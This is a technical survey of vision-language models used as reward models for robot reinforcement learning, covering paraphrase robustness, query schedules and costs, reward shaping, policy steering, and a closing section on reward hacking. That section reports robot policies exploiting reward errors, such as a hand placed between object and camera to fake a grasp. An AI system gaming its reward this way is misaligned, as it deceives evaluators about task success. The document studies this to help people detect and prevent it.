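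### Rewording the instruction

A reward model should give the same trajectory the same reward when two instructions mean the same thing. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, using 2,390 real-robot trajectories with known progress and 21,673 verified paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per trajectory. The paraphrases changed individual words, the sentence structure, or how the instruction expressed the action and goal.

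Rewording alone substantially changed the progress scores of many proprietary and open VLMs, and could change a judgment from failure to success or the reverse. The effect grew as the wording moved further from the original. Using larger models or explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Reward models trained on robot trajectories were much more stable.

A paraphrase test, which scores the same videos with different wordings of the task, should report how much each attempt's score varies and how often its verdict changes. Even a small difference in score can change the verdict. If the success threshold is 0.6, a near miss that scores 0.55 with one wording and 0.65 with another changes from failure to success. Stable scores can still be inaccurate, since a model that gives every video 0.5 is perfectly stable.

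The choice of sentence matters even when a policy trains on a single fixed one. The builder can test several wordings on recorded attempts and keep the one that best separates successes from failures. The builder should then check that wording on a second set of attempts, because it may have done best partly by luck.

Other harmless changes can alter a verdict. *GridWM-Judge*, a benchmark built on six simple grid worlds, found that VLM judges' verdicts could change when the evidence was reordered or the same scene was drawn differently.

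### Changing the camera, room and robot

The last step is to test the model on robots and rooms it has not seen. Chen's RoboJev, a 27-billion-parameter VLM released in October 2026, shows why this matters. It was fine-tuned on 52,598 robot attempts to judge whether a task has succeeded. It receives ten frames from the main camera, plus the final frame from any other cameras, and outputs a probability of success.

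Chen measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. A model that always answers "success" gets 50%, however many successes the test contains. The other measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so it needs no threshold.

The table compares 268 new attempts on the SO-101, a robot arm that was also in the training data, with 459 attempts from laboratory and robot combinations that were not:

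| Model | SO-101, balanced accuracy | Unseen settings, balanced accuracy | Unseen settings, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% | 0.890 |
| Same model before robot fine-tuning | 88.1% | 79.4% | 0.900 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% | 0.865 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% | 0.862 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 0.861 |
| Robometer 4B | 67.7% | 59.8% | 0.818 |

Fine-tuning improved results on the SO-101 by seven percentage points but did not improve them in unseen settings. Much of the gain on the SO-101 came from familiar tasks. On two tasks that Chen left out of the robot training, RoboJev reached 92.5%, compared with 91.3% for the model before fine-tuning and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The GPT and Claude models received only four frames, so they might do better with the same images as RoboJev.

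Robometer's AUROC of 0.818 in unseen settings suggests that it ranked attempts fairly well, but its balanced accuracy was only 59.8%, evidently because the fixed threshold of 0.5 didn't suit its scores. RoboJev had a milder version of this problem. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual success rates grew from 0.03 on the SO-101 to 0.15 in unseen settings, where its predictions were often too low. A few dozen labelled attempts from the new setting would help the builder choose a better threshold.

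Balanced accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight, although they are not equally bad in a reward. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts. A model that recognises 95% of successes and 70% of failures has a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, as does a model that recognises 70% of successes and 95% of failures. Yet 74% of the attempts rewarded by the first model are failures, compared with 39% for the second. A test should therefore report the false positive rate separately and, if possible, use the success rate expected at the start of training.

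FailBench covers a wider range of settings, with 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. About three quarters of its failures happened naturally. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 models, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Its accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across sources, so a score from one source is a poor guide to performance on another. The test did not include the newer GPT-6 and Claude models from Chen's comparison.

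Fine-tuning for failure detection did not help here either. All five specialised models that could be compared with their original VLMs did worse. Together with the paraphrase results, this suggests that training on robot data can make a reward model less sensitive to wording without making it more accurate on other people's robots.

The hardest attempts involved assembling tightly fitting parts, and no model exceeded 0.60 on them. Models did well when they could see which object had moved, but poorly when success depended on whether two parts were touching. The one model whose reasoning the team examined closely tended to assume success when the evidence was ambiguous, and more reasoning did not correct this.

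Cropping the image helped somewhat. Gemini 3 Flash was first given four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and marked the area that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. It then judged the cropped video. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 wrong, raising average balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. The gain was 11 percentage points on one simulated source with small objects in a wide view, but accuracy fell by 2 to 4.5 points on three of the other sources with both successes and failures. A crop can enlarge the place where a peg meets its hole, but it can also remove evidence needed for the verdict, so it should go through the same test as any other change to the reward model.

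## How often to query the model and what it costs

A reward model can score a robot after every step, every few steps or once per episode. More frequent scores give the learning algorithm more information about which actions helped, but they require more computation, or higher API fees if the model runs on someone else's computers. They also add delay if the robot has to stand still until each score arrives, and every query is another chance to reward the wrong thing.

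### A budget of 6,000 steps

The real-robot runs of Lee and colleagues make a convenient example. Each lasted 6,000 steps, in episodes of at most 70 steps, so there were at least 86 episodes. The team scored each episode once, at the end. Other schedules would have led to very different totals:

| When the model scores | Queries | Frames the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, from the current frame | 6,000 | 6,000 |
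| Every step, from the whole video so far | 6,000 | about 214,000 |
| Every step, from eight frames of the video so far | 6,000 | about 46,000 |
| Every ten steps, from the current frame | about 600 | about 600 |
| End of each episode, from eight frames | 86 | 688 |

The second row is so large because the model processes the first frame of each episode 70 times, the second frame 69 times, and so on, for a total of 70 × 71/2 = 2,485 frames per episode. Doubling the episode length to 140 steps would roughly quadruple this to 9,870. Some models can avoid this repetition. If the score for each frame depends only on that frame and earlier ones, as with Robometer, a single pass after the episode can produce all the scores.

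### What a query costs in time and money

Rocamonde and colleagues could score every step because CLIP needs only one pass per frame and a graphics card can process many frames at once.

A generative VLM needs more computation. It turns each image into many tokens, the small units in which it handles text and images, and processes them together with the prompt. It then generates its answer one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each token, so long answers cause most of the delay. Wu and colleagues measured about 0.34 to 0.41 seconds per query for their fine-tuned models, but about 7 seconds when the model first wrote a comparison of two frames.

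Two other teams published timings in 2026. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter VLM to write a short piece of reasoning and a progress score at each time step, and compared its speed with that of two large commercial models. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, timed their own small video-comparison model and several others on one attempt of 125 frames, giving only upper limits. The last column shows how long the example budget would take with one score after another:

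| Model | Time per score | 6,000 scores |
|---|---|---|
| RARM | under 0.01 s | under 1 minute |
| Robometer | under 0.1 s | under 10 minutes |
| Robo-Dopamine | under 0.3 s | under 30 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues, score only | 0.34–0.41 s | 34–41 minutes |
| SOLE-R1 | 1 s | 1.7 hours |
| Wu and colleagues, with written comparison | about 7 s | about 12 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.05 s | 13 hours |
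| GPT-5 | 9.15 s | 15 hours |

The teams used different hardware and inputs, so only the large differences mean much.

For prices, the best figures come from Memmel and colleagues, who recorded the average cost of scoring one attempt with Describe and Assess. The last two columns multiply their averages by 86 episodes and by 6,000 steps:

| Model | One attempt | One score per episode | One score per step |
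|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.035, 24 s | $3.01, 34 minutes | $210, 40 hours |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.039, 26 s | $3.35, 37 minutes | $234, 43 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.060, 58 s | $5.16, 83 minutes | $360, 97 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.015, 37 s | $1.29, 53 minutes | $90, 62 hours |

Scoring each episode once costs little compared with a robot and someone to look after it. Even with a score at every step, the delay would probably be a bigger problem than the cost. The cheapest model is not the fastest, so it is worth comparing both price and speed.

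Training runs in simulation are much longer. Yang and colleagues trained each simulated agent for a million steps. Scoring every step with Gemini 3.1 Pro at these rates would cost $35,000 and take 274 days, while RARM would take less than three hours. Running queries in parallel would reduce the time but not the cost.

### When the robot has to wait

A policy can choose its next action without the reward, which only the learning algorithm needs, often much later. The robot can therefore keep moving while the model computes the score, unless the score determines when the episode ends or the policy takes the progress score as an input.

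If the robot has to wait for the model, a robot that takes five steps a second would need 20 minutes of movement for 6,000 steps, and waiting 0.4 seconds at every step would add 40 minutes. The pauses can also change the task, since a tilted cup keeps pouring while the arm stands still. A simulator avoids this second problem because the program can pause the simulation.

### How errors add up

Suppose a model wrongly reports success on 1% of the frames in failed attempts. Checking one frame of a failed attempt gives a 1% chance of rewarding it, but checking all 70 frames raises the chance of at least one false positive to 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%, if the errors are independent. Errors tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but probably still far above 1%.

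This does the most harm when a single positive result ends the episode. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a learned simulator, ends the episode as soon as Robometer classifies any stretch of the video as a success, and discards the remaining frames. One mistake can then teach the policy that a failed attempt was complete.

More queries aren't always worse, however. If the reward is an average of many scores, independent errors partly cancel out.

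### Filling in the steps between queries

The simplest way to reduce the number of queries is to query the model once every K steps and reuse its score until the next query, as Wu and colleagues do. At K = 10, the example budget drops from 6,000 queries to about 600.

Suppose the model estimates progress at 0.3 at step 20 and 0.5 at step 30. Holding the score gives 0.3 to every step from 20 to 29. If the robot drops the orange at step 22, it still collects 0.3 at each step until the next query. Linear interpolation instead gives 0.32 to step 21, 0.34 to step 22, and so on. Schroeder and colleagues interpolate this way, and so do Memmel and colleagues between their eight frames. The program then has to wait for the later score, and interpolation hides anything that happened between the two queries. If the robot picked up the orange at step 29, the earlier steps also get credit for it.

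Holding each score for ten steps leaves the expected amount of undeserved reward unchanged. With a tenth of the queries, the model makes about a tenth as many mistakes, but each mistake lasts ten steps.

### Scoring stored attempts

Another option is to store the attempts and score them in batches, as the CLIP method does. The model still processes as many frames, but the robot no longer waits for it. This works best with algorithms that can learn from old experience. Wu and colleagues used PPO, a common algorithm that learns from the current policy's attempts, so the model must score those attempts before the next update, though not before the next action.

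The saving is larger for recorded data, which needs scoring only once. Memmel and colleagues scored 150 recorded demonstrations of moving a book (50 good, 50 poor and 50 failed) and then trained a policy for 50,000 steps. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's average price, scoring that many demonstrations would cost about $5, regardless of how long the training lasted.

Scores that arrive after an attempt ends can't be used to stop it early, though. A robot that puts the orange in the bowl at step 30 may knock it out again during the next 40 steps, and the scores can't warn of damage before it happens.

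### Training a smaller model

A large model can also label data to train a small one, which then does the frequent scoring. RL-VLM-F and ERL-VLM do this for each set of tasks, with as few as 75 queries per task in one household simulator. Lee and colleagues considered their labelling process too slow and complicated to run during reinforcement learning, so they used it once, to train RoboReward.

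Whether training a reward model saves money depends on the query schedule. Suppose 45,000 labels, roughly the size of RoboReward's training set, cost as much as 45,000 direct queries. Under the example budget, training policies would use that many queries in seven and a half runs at one query per step, or in 523 runs at one query per episode. Someone who trains a few policies and scores only finished attempts therefore has little financial reason to train a reward model, though accuracy or speed may still justify it.

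The small model inherits the large one's mistakes, and it may need fresh labels from time to time as the policy starts to behave in new ways.

### Carrying a running state

A model can avoid reprocessing the video by keeping information from earlier steps. REMORA updates a small visual memory. SOLE-R1 takes its previous progress score as input, along with the task, the first frame and the most recent frames. If the input included four recent frames, each query would use at most five frames, or about 30,000 over the whole budget instead of 214,000.

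Each call depends on the previous answer, so the calls for one episode have to run in sequence. At one second per call, scoring 70 steps takes 70 seconds, even with spare hardware. Several episodes can still run in parallel.

An early mistake can also persist, because a model that has just given a progress score of 60% may be unlikely to give 20% next. During training, Schroeder and colleagues sometimes left out the previous score so that the model had to rely on the video. That should reduce its dependence on earlier scores but probably doesn't remove it.

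### RARM: no reward without a confident match

Yang and colleagues avoid large models during training altogether. RARM compares the robot's recent movements with one video of a successful attempt:

1. The program cuts the successful video into overlapping clips of five frames and gives each clip a progress value between 0 and 1, according to its position in the video.
2. During practice, a small network compares the robot's latest clip with every clip from the successful video.
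3. The program finds the best match. If the match is good enough and lies further along than any progress accepted so far, the robot receives a reward of 1.
4. Otherwise the reward is 0 and the recorded progress stays where it was.

The network scores distinctive movements higher than uneventful ones, so each reference clip needs its own threshold. To set it, the program compares the successful video with itself, takes the highest score m that the reference clip achieves, and subtracts 0.5. If m is 6.2, the threshold is 5.7, so a new clip scoring 5.9 would pass and one scoring 5.4 would not.

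The network learned from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, without robot data. It doesn't take text as input, so it isn't strictly a vision-language model. A video of a successful attempt specifies the task instead of a sentence. In one simulated task, Yang and colleagues used a video generator to make that video from a starting image and a written instruction, and the agents learned about as well as they did with a real demonstration.

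The threshold matters because progress can only go up. One overestimate earns an undeserved reward and blocks the rewards for the steps the robot skipped. The team compared a successful and a failed attempt at folding a shirt, where an attempt earned a reward of 1 each time the model's progress estimate reached a new high. The failed attempt earned half as much as the successful one with RARM, 88% as much with Robometer, and 97% as much with GVL. When the team removed the threshold from RARM, the failed attempt earned almost twice as much as the successful one. This is only one pair of attempts, but removing the threshold also slowed learning in the two simulated tasks where the team tried it.

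RARM has trouble with repetitive tasks, where similar moments occur at different stages. It also may not recognise a valid solution that looks different from the example.

One extension would be to send only the uncertain clips to a large VLM, though no results for this combination seem to have been published. RARM scores a clip every four steps on a real robot, which would make about 1,500 clips in the example budget. If 10% were uncertain, the VLM would receive about 150 queries, not many more than if it were queried once per episode. The reduction in queries would be smallest early in training, when most of what the robot does looks unlike a success. Clips that were scored confidently but wrongly would not be sent to the VLM, so it could not correct them.

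### Having the VLM write a program once

The most economical schedule queries the VLM only before training begins. In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a picture of the starting scene and one of the finished task. GPT-4 divided the task into subtasks and wrote short programs to find the objects in an image and check whether each subtask was complete. These programs then supplied the reward without further queries, whether training lasted 6,000 steps or 6 million.

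The team tested each program on two expert attempts and 100 random ones. A check for a subtask had to succeed on both expert attempts and on no more than a small share of the random ones. If the check didn't meet this standard, GPT-4 tried again. Most programs needed a few tries, and the one for recognising an M-shaped object worked only after 11 failed tries.

In small grid worlds, agents trained with these extra rewards learned faster than agents rewarded only for finishing, and solved a key-and-door puzzle that the others could not. Success rates also generally improved for a simulated robot arm that had to push or slide a block. On three harder robot tasks, the team did not train new policies and only checked whether the programs gave better policies higher scores.

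The programs mostly recognised objects by colour and shape. This is difficult in Meta-World, where the robot is nearly the same colour as the objects it handles, and shadows and overlapping objects also cause problems. One program counted the key as picked up when it was no longer visible, which would also happen if something covered it. Random attempts may never trigger this mistake, but training rewards a policy for triggering it.

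RoboStep's reward programs avoid the trouble with colours and shadows by reading object positions from a simulator, but they need a simulated copy of the scene.

### One score or many

A single score at the end requires few model queries, but it doesn't show which of the 70 actions earned it. Suppose a good grasp raises the final score by one point on average, while everything else in the episode adds variation with a standard deviation of one point. Comparing eight episodes with a good grasp to eight without it would give a difference of one point with a standard error of 0.5, which is barely convincing and uses 16 of the 86 episodes to learn about one action. A score right after the grasp, with a standard deviation of 0.25, would show the difference more clearly after one episode of each kind.

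The problem is smaller when the policy makes fewer decisions. Lee et al. and Yang et al. both used DSRL, which leaves a pretrained policy unchanged and trains a second one to steer it. In Yang et al.'s drawer task, an episode had up to 175 steps, but the second policy made seven decisions. Folding a shirt took up to 40 decisions over 1,000 steps.

Their real-robot results show how much this matters. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials after 30 and after 90 practice episodes:

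| Task | Before practice | Success or failure at the end | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 16, then 23 | 17, then 20 | 19, then 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 9, then 20 | 13, then 20 | 17, then 25 |
| Handing over a container | 2 | 5, then 14 | 3, then 5 | 14, then 23 |
| Folding a shirt | 2 | 2, then 7 | 4, then 9 | 4, then 25 |

A person's verdict at the end of each attempt worked well for the drawer and the eraser. It was nearly useless for the shirt, because the robot almost never completed all three stages, so almost every attempt got the same label. However, the team tested only a yes-or-no verdict. A grade from 1 to 5 could have rewarded a partly folded shirt without extra queries, so the comparison probably overstates the disadvantage of scoring at the end.

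Frequent scores are also of little use if they are wrong, as Robometer's results for the container show. This seems to be a common weakness. Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots and found that the best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select or filter them. But the step-by-step scores tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the actual state of the task. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress.

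A useful compromise is a single query after the episode that returns a score for each frame, as in Describe and Assess. With eight frames from a 70-step episode, the algorithm can narrow a change in progress down to about ten steps, and it still has only 86 scored attempts.

### Choosing a schedule

The choice depends first on whether anything needs the score before the episode ends. If the score has to stop the robot or tell the policy which stage it has reached, the model must keep up with the robot. The shortest possible interval between queries, in steps, is

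K = delay in seconds × steps per second

rounded up. At five steps a second, a delay of 0.4 seconds allows a query every two steps, and SOLE-R1's delay of one second allows one every five. GPT-5, at 9.15 seconds, would manage one query every 46 steps, which is little better than waiting for the end. Immediate feedback therefore calls for a small model on local hardware.

For a real robot with episodes of up to about 100 steps, it is normally best to query the model once, at the end of the episode, and ask for a grade rather than a yes or no, provided nothing needs the score immediately. The best available model is affordable at that rate. For longer tasks with several stages, the same query should return scores for several frames, with more frames for longer videos so that short events don't fall between them. RARM is a good alternative if one successful video is available and the task isn't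 repetitive.

Training in a simulator usually involves too many steps to query a large VLM at each one. If the training code can read object positions, a reward program takes the least compute. If it has only images, an embedding model or a small trained reward model can score every step, and a large VLM can check a sample of finished attempts.

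## Training the policy and detecting exploited rewards

Before training starts, the builder has to decide how to convert the model's scores into a reward. This choice can determine whether a robot learns to finish a task or to stop just short of it, even when the scores are the same. It also affects how much reward the robot can gain from the model's mistakes.

### Turning a score into a reward

Take the orange example again, with scores of 0.25 for the approach, 0.28 for hovering beside the bowl and 0.31 for success, and suppose that the frame before the arm moves scores 0.20. The successful attempt ends at step 50, and the failed one hovers until step 200. Without discounting, they compare as follows:

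| Reward | Success | Hovering failure | Behaviour it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at every step | 12.56 | 54.50 | Reaching a high score and staying there |
| Change in score at every step | 0.11 | 0.08 | Ending with a higher score than at the start |
| One payment of 1 for reaching 0.30 | 1 | 0 | Crossing the threshold by any route |
| Final score, paid once at the end | 0.31 | 0.28 | Finishing in a way the model rates highly |
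| Weight on recorded actions | 20 | 1 | Repeating actions from highly rated attempts |

The last row is a ratio of weights, calculated as exp(final score/0.01).

Paying the score at every step is the simplest option. Schroeder and colleagues do this with SOLE-R1, whose progress score p runs from −100 to 100:

r = ψ clip(p, −c, c)

Here c cuts off extreme scores and ψ rescales the result. With c = 100 and ψ = 0.01, a progress score of 60 becomes a reward of 0.6. The team also tried a reward based on changes in progress and found that the plain score was sufficient. Memmel and colleagues also used the plain progress score in their fruit-and-bowl experiment. The policy is less likely to learn to hover when a near miss scores far below a success, or when the episode continues after success.

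A single reward for crossing a threshold, as in BiMI, gives no credit for partial progress, and a near miss that crosses the threshold earns as much as a success. A reward at the end of the episode, as in the RoboReward experiments, can give partial credit but doesn't show which action earned it. If the model grades only the final state, the robot also isn't penalized for spilling something on the way.

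Weighting recorded actions is closer to imitation, because the policy learns to copy the recordings, especially the highly rated parts. Since the recordings are fixed, the policy can't discover new behaviour that the model overrates by trial and error. It will still copy any recorded mistakes that the model rated highly.

### Why changes in score add up to the last minus the first

Let s₀ be the score of the first frame and s_T the score of the last. If the reward at each step is the change in score, the total for the episode is

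(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s_T − s_{T−1}) = s_T − s₀

Every score in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, which makes this a telescoping sum.

In the orange example, the success now earns 0.31 − 0.20 = 0.11 and the hovering failure earns 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08. The success earns more because each of the 150 hovering steps adds zero reward. Moving the orange away from the bowl and back also earns nothing, since the robot loses 0.03 and then regains it.

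The success gets only 0.03 more reward than the near miss, which is the difference between their final scores. If the model gave the near miss a final score of 0.32, the near miss would get more reward, 0.12 to 0.11. Rewarding changes in score corrects the error that comes from adding up scores, but it doesn't help when the model ranks the final frames wrongly.

Discounting makes the cancellation inexact because it reduces later changes more than earlier ones. Suppose both attempts rise from 0.20 to 0.25 on the first step. At γ = 0.99, the successful attempt has a return of 0.087 and the failed one 0.068, so the successful attempt still ranks higher. A robot that is already hovering can always gain by finishing, because the last change is positive.

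The method breaks if the builder replaces negative changes with zero to avoid penalizing the robot. The robot can then earn 20 × 0.03 = 0.60 by moving the orange to the bowl and away again 20 times, over five times the reward for succeeding.

Noise is a more common problem. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.028. The real change in the successful attempt averages only 0.11/50 = 0.0022 per step. Most of the noise cancels in the total, but the rewards for individual steps are a poor guide to which actions helped. Measuring the change over ten steps raises the average real change to 0.022 without increasing the noise.

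### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Rewarding changes in score resembles potential-based shaping, an older method with a mathematical guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied how to add hints to a reward without changing which policy is best. Hints can outweigh the goal, as in an example from Brown University lecture slides (2024) where an agent has to ride a bicycle to a destination and gets an extra reward for keeping its balance. The balancing rewards can add up to more than the reward for arriving, so the best policy may be to ride in circles.

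The safe form of hint uses a *potential* Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, its reward becomes

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where R is the true reward. A policy that is best for this new reward is also best for R. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless one knows more about the problem.

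The reason is again a telescoping sum, and the factor γ makes it exact. After T steps, the discounted hints add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero in a task that never ends. In an episode that ends, setting the final state's potential to zero removes the term. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which no policy can change because s₀ is the state before the agent acts.

Suppose the orange task has a true reward of 1 for success and uses the VLM score as the potential. Without discounting, the success earns 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and the hovering failure earns 0 − 0.20 = −0.20. The difference between them is 1, the same as without the hints. It would still be 1 if the model gave hovering a score of 0.90, although that error could slow learning.

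Without the true reward, both attempts earn −0.20. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't help here because every policy is equally good when the true reward is always zero, and the hints don't change that. The plain change in score favours the success, 0.11 to 0.08, but only because it keeps the final score in the total, so it depends on the model getting that score right.

When training on recorded data, Memmel and colleagues call their changes in score "potential-based", but they don't add these changes to a true reward. The guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy therefore doesn't apply, and only the method's results support it.

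### Steering a frozen policy through its noise

Large robot policies are difficult to train directly by reinforcement learning because updating them takes a lot of computation and can be unstable. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) avoids these problems with DSRL, the method used in several of the real-robot results with VLM rewards.

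DSRL works with *diffusion policies* and the closely related flow policies. These produce an action by starting with random numbers, called noise, and refining them in several steps. In the versions that DSRL uses, the refinement itself involves no chance, so the same observation and the same noise always lead to the same action. The noise is normally random, but DSRL trains a second, much smaller policy to choose it:

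1. The small policy receives the observation and chooses the noise.
2. The frozen policy turns the noise into an action, and the robot carries it out.
3. The reward arrives from a person, a sensor or a reward model.
4. A standard learning algorithm updates the small policy, treating the noise as its action and the frozen policy as part of the environment.

For example, a policy trained on many household tasks might reach for a cone when given most noise vectors and for a banana when given a few others. DSRL can learn which noise vectors lead to the banana without changing the policy's weights or needing access to them. The builder only needs to be able to set the noise and observe the action.

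Many noise vectors lead to almost the same action, so trying each one on the robot would waste time. One version of DSRL therefore learns the value of actions from the robot's experience, then runs the frozen policy on other noise vectors to see which actions they produce. In a simulated task, the version without this step needed about twice as much practice.

On a real arm, Wagenmaker and colleagues started with a policy trained on ten demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl. It succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, and after about 40 practice episodes with DSRL it succeeded in 9. RLPD, a method that trained a new policy from the same demonstrations and practice, succeeded in none. The team also steered π0, a general-purpose policy with 3.3 billion parameters:

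| Task | Practice episodes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on a toaster | 80 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Putting a spoon on a plate | 65 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All these experiments used a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, not a VLM score. They show that DSRL learns quickly from a simple reward, but they don't test it with an incorrect one. Since the frozen policy produces every action, the robot probably has fewer opportunities to find strange movements that a reward model wrongly scores highly. It can still learn to repeat an ordinary mistake, such as picking up the wrong object, if the model rewards it.

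The frozen policy also limits what the robot can learn. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that DSRL could recover from poor training data as long as the original policy sometimes completed the task. When Schroeder and colleagues used SOLE-R1's scores to steer a policy in a long, cluttered task with an ambiguous instruction, success rose from 2% to a median of only 12%, though steering with a sparse reward failed completely.

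*OGPO* (2026) includes a variant, DSRL+, that considers several noise vectors at each step, uses the one with the highest estimated value, and trains the small policy to imitate its past successes. If a VLM decided what counts as a success, the policy would imitate the false positives too.

### Learning from better-than-expected actions

A policy can also learn from an action's *advantage*, which measures how much better things went after the action than one would have expected beforehand. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, use advantages to train a large robot policy at the company Physical Intelligence. Their method, RECAP, works as follows:

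1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an expert taking over to correct it, and a person labels each episode as a success or a failure.
2. A value model, built on a small VLM, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Each step costs 1, and a failed episode ends with a large penalty.
3. The program calculates the advantage of each recorded action from these predictions.
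4. The policy trains on all the recordings, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. The expert's corrections always count as positive.
5. When the robot is in use, its input always contains "Advantage: positive".

The advantage over N steps is

A = rewards over the N steps + V(after) − V(before)

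where V is the value model's prediction. Suppose the model expects success in 40 steps, so V = −40. Ten steps later it expects success in another 25. The advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = 5, because the robot is five steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If it drops the object instead and the model now expects 60 more steps, the advantage is −10 − 60 + 40 = −30.

An older method, advantage-weighted regression, uses these numbers to weight imitation. With weights of exp(A/10), the first stretch of behaviour would count about 33 times as much as the second, so the policy would learn almost nothing from the second. Amin and colleagues keep the bad example and label it, so the policy can learn how bad behaviour differs from good.

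The method more than doubled successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot could make espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. These results are strong evidence that training on advantages works for long and difficult tasks, but weaker evidence for VLM rewards, because people labelled the outcomes and experts corrected some mistakes.

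Memmel and colleagues replaced the human labels with progress scores from Describe and Assess. They defined advantage in two ways. The first is the change in score over a short series of actions, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 gives 0.2. The second is the discounted sum of all later changes in the attempt, minus the average for the whole dataset. With little discounting, the second definition can make the last steps of a perfect attempt look worse than average because there is little progress left to make.

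They tested advantage labels in two tasks with a two-armed robot. In the first, the robot had to move a red book from a shelf to a box. A policy trained to imitate both the good and poor demonstrations succeeded in 20% of trials. Training with advantage labels, which also used the failed demonstrations, raised the success rate to 100%.

In the second task, the robot had to pull a particular book from a row. The team trained a policy on only the 35% of recorded action sequences with the highest advantages. A policy trained on all the recordings had a competitive success rate but often took unnecessary actions. Successful attempts took 18.8 seconds on average with filtering and 28.5 seconds without it. The rewards from TOPReward and Robometer worked less well because they gave similar scores to good and poor actions.

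### How a policy finds the model's mistakes

A policy in training keeps trying new behaviour and repeats whatever earns a high reward. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy earns high rewards by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the reward model.

Suppose a success always scores 0.31 and near misses score 0.28 on average. Each kind of near miss has its own fixed error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. A given kind of near miss then has about a 0.13% chance of outscoring a success. A test on 20 different recorded near misses would have less than a 3% chance of including one that does. A policy that tries 1,000 different near misses has a 74% chance of finding at least one that outscores a success, and training then makes that behaviour more common.

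Human evaluators can also make mistakes that a policy learns to exploit. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to the evaluators to be holding the object. The evaluators understood the task, but the image didn't give them enough information about depth. The team solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

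In a 2025 Stanford project, students found a similar problem with a VLM. They used Gemma-3, an open model from Google, to reward a simulated arm for moving its gripper to a target. Before training, they compared the model's rewards with the true distance between gripper and target. The correlation was 0.6 when both were equally far from the camera, but −0.2 when one was in front of the other.

The trained policy exploited this weakness. Over 80% of its attempts ended with the gripper roughly in line with the target as seen from the camera, but often at the wrong depth. Only 7% reached the target. When the students trained a policy with a front view in half of the simulations and a side view in the other half, the success rate rose to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended fairly close to the target. The project covered one task and few training runs, so the exact figures may not apply to other robots.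 But the test before training had already revealed the weakness, in far less time than the roughly 35 hours that training took.

Schroeder and colleagues studied reward hacking on a larger scale. They trained policies from scratch on 40 simulated and real tasks, with no reward except a model's score. Policies reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks when SOLE-R1 provided the score, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini 3 Pro.

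For each task, the team compared the model's highest progress estimate with the highest true reward, averaged over attempts. If the estimate was high but the true reward was low, the policy had exploited the model. If both were low, the model had scored the failure correctly but had not given the policy enough guidance. Most failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models came from exploitation, while SOLE-R1 more often gave too little guidance. Exploitation is harder to notice because the training curve appears to show success.

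The team also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and recorded the main cause of each failure:

| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not see the object's state clearly | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on signs that usually go with success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
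| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The sample is small and SOLE-R1's developers did the classifying, but the pattern matches the comparison of reported and true success.

SOLE-R1's training data seem to be part of the reason. For the simulated part, the team inserted random actions into expert demonstrations, which produced real mistakes and recoveries. Policies more often exploited a version trained only on expert videos and reversed clips, so reversed clips are useful but don't replace actual failures. Removing the written reasoning instead made the scores flatter and noisier, so more policies failed for lack of guidance.

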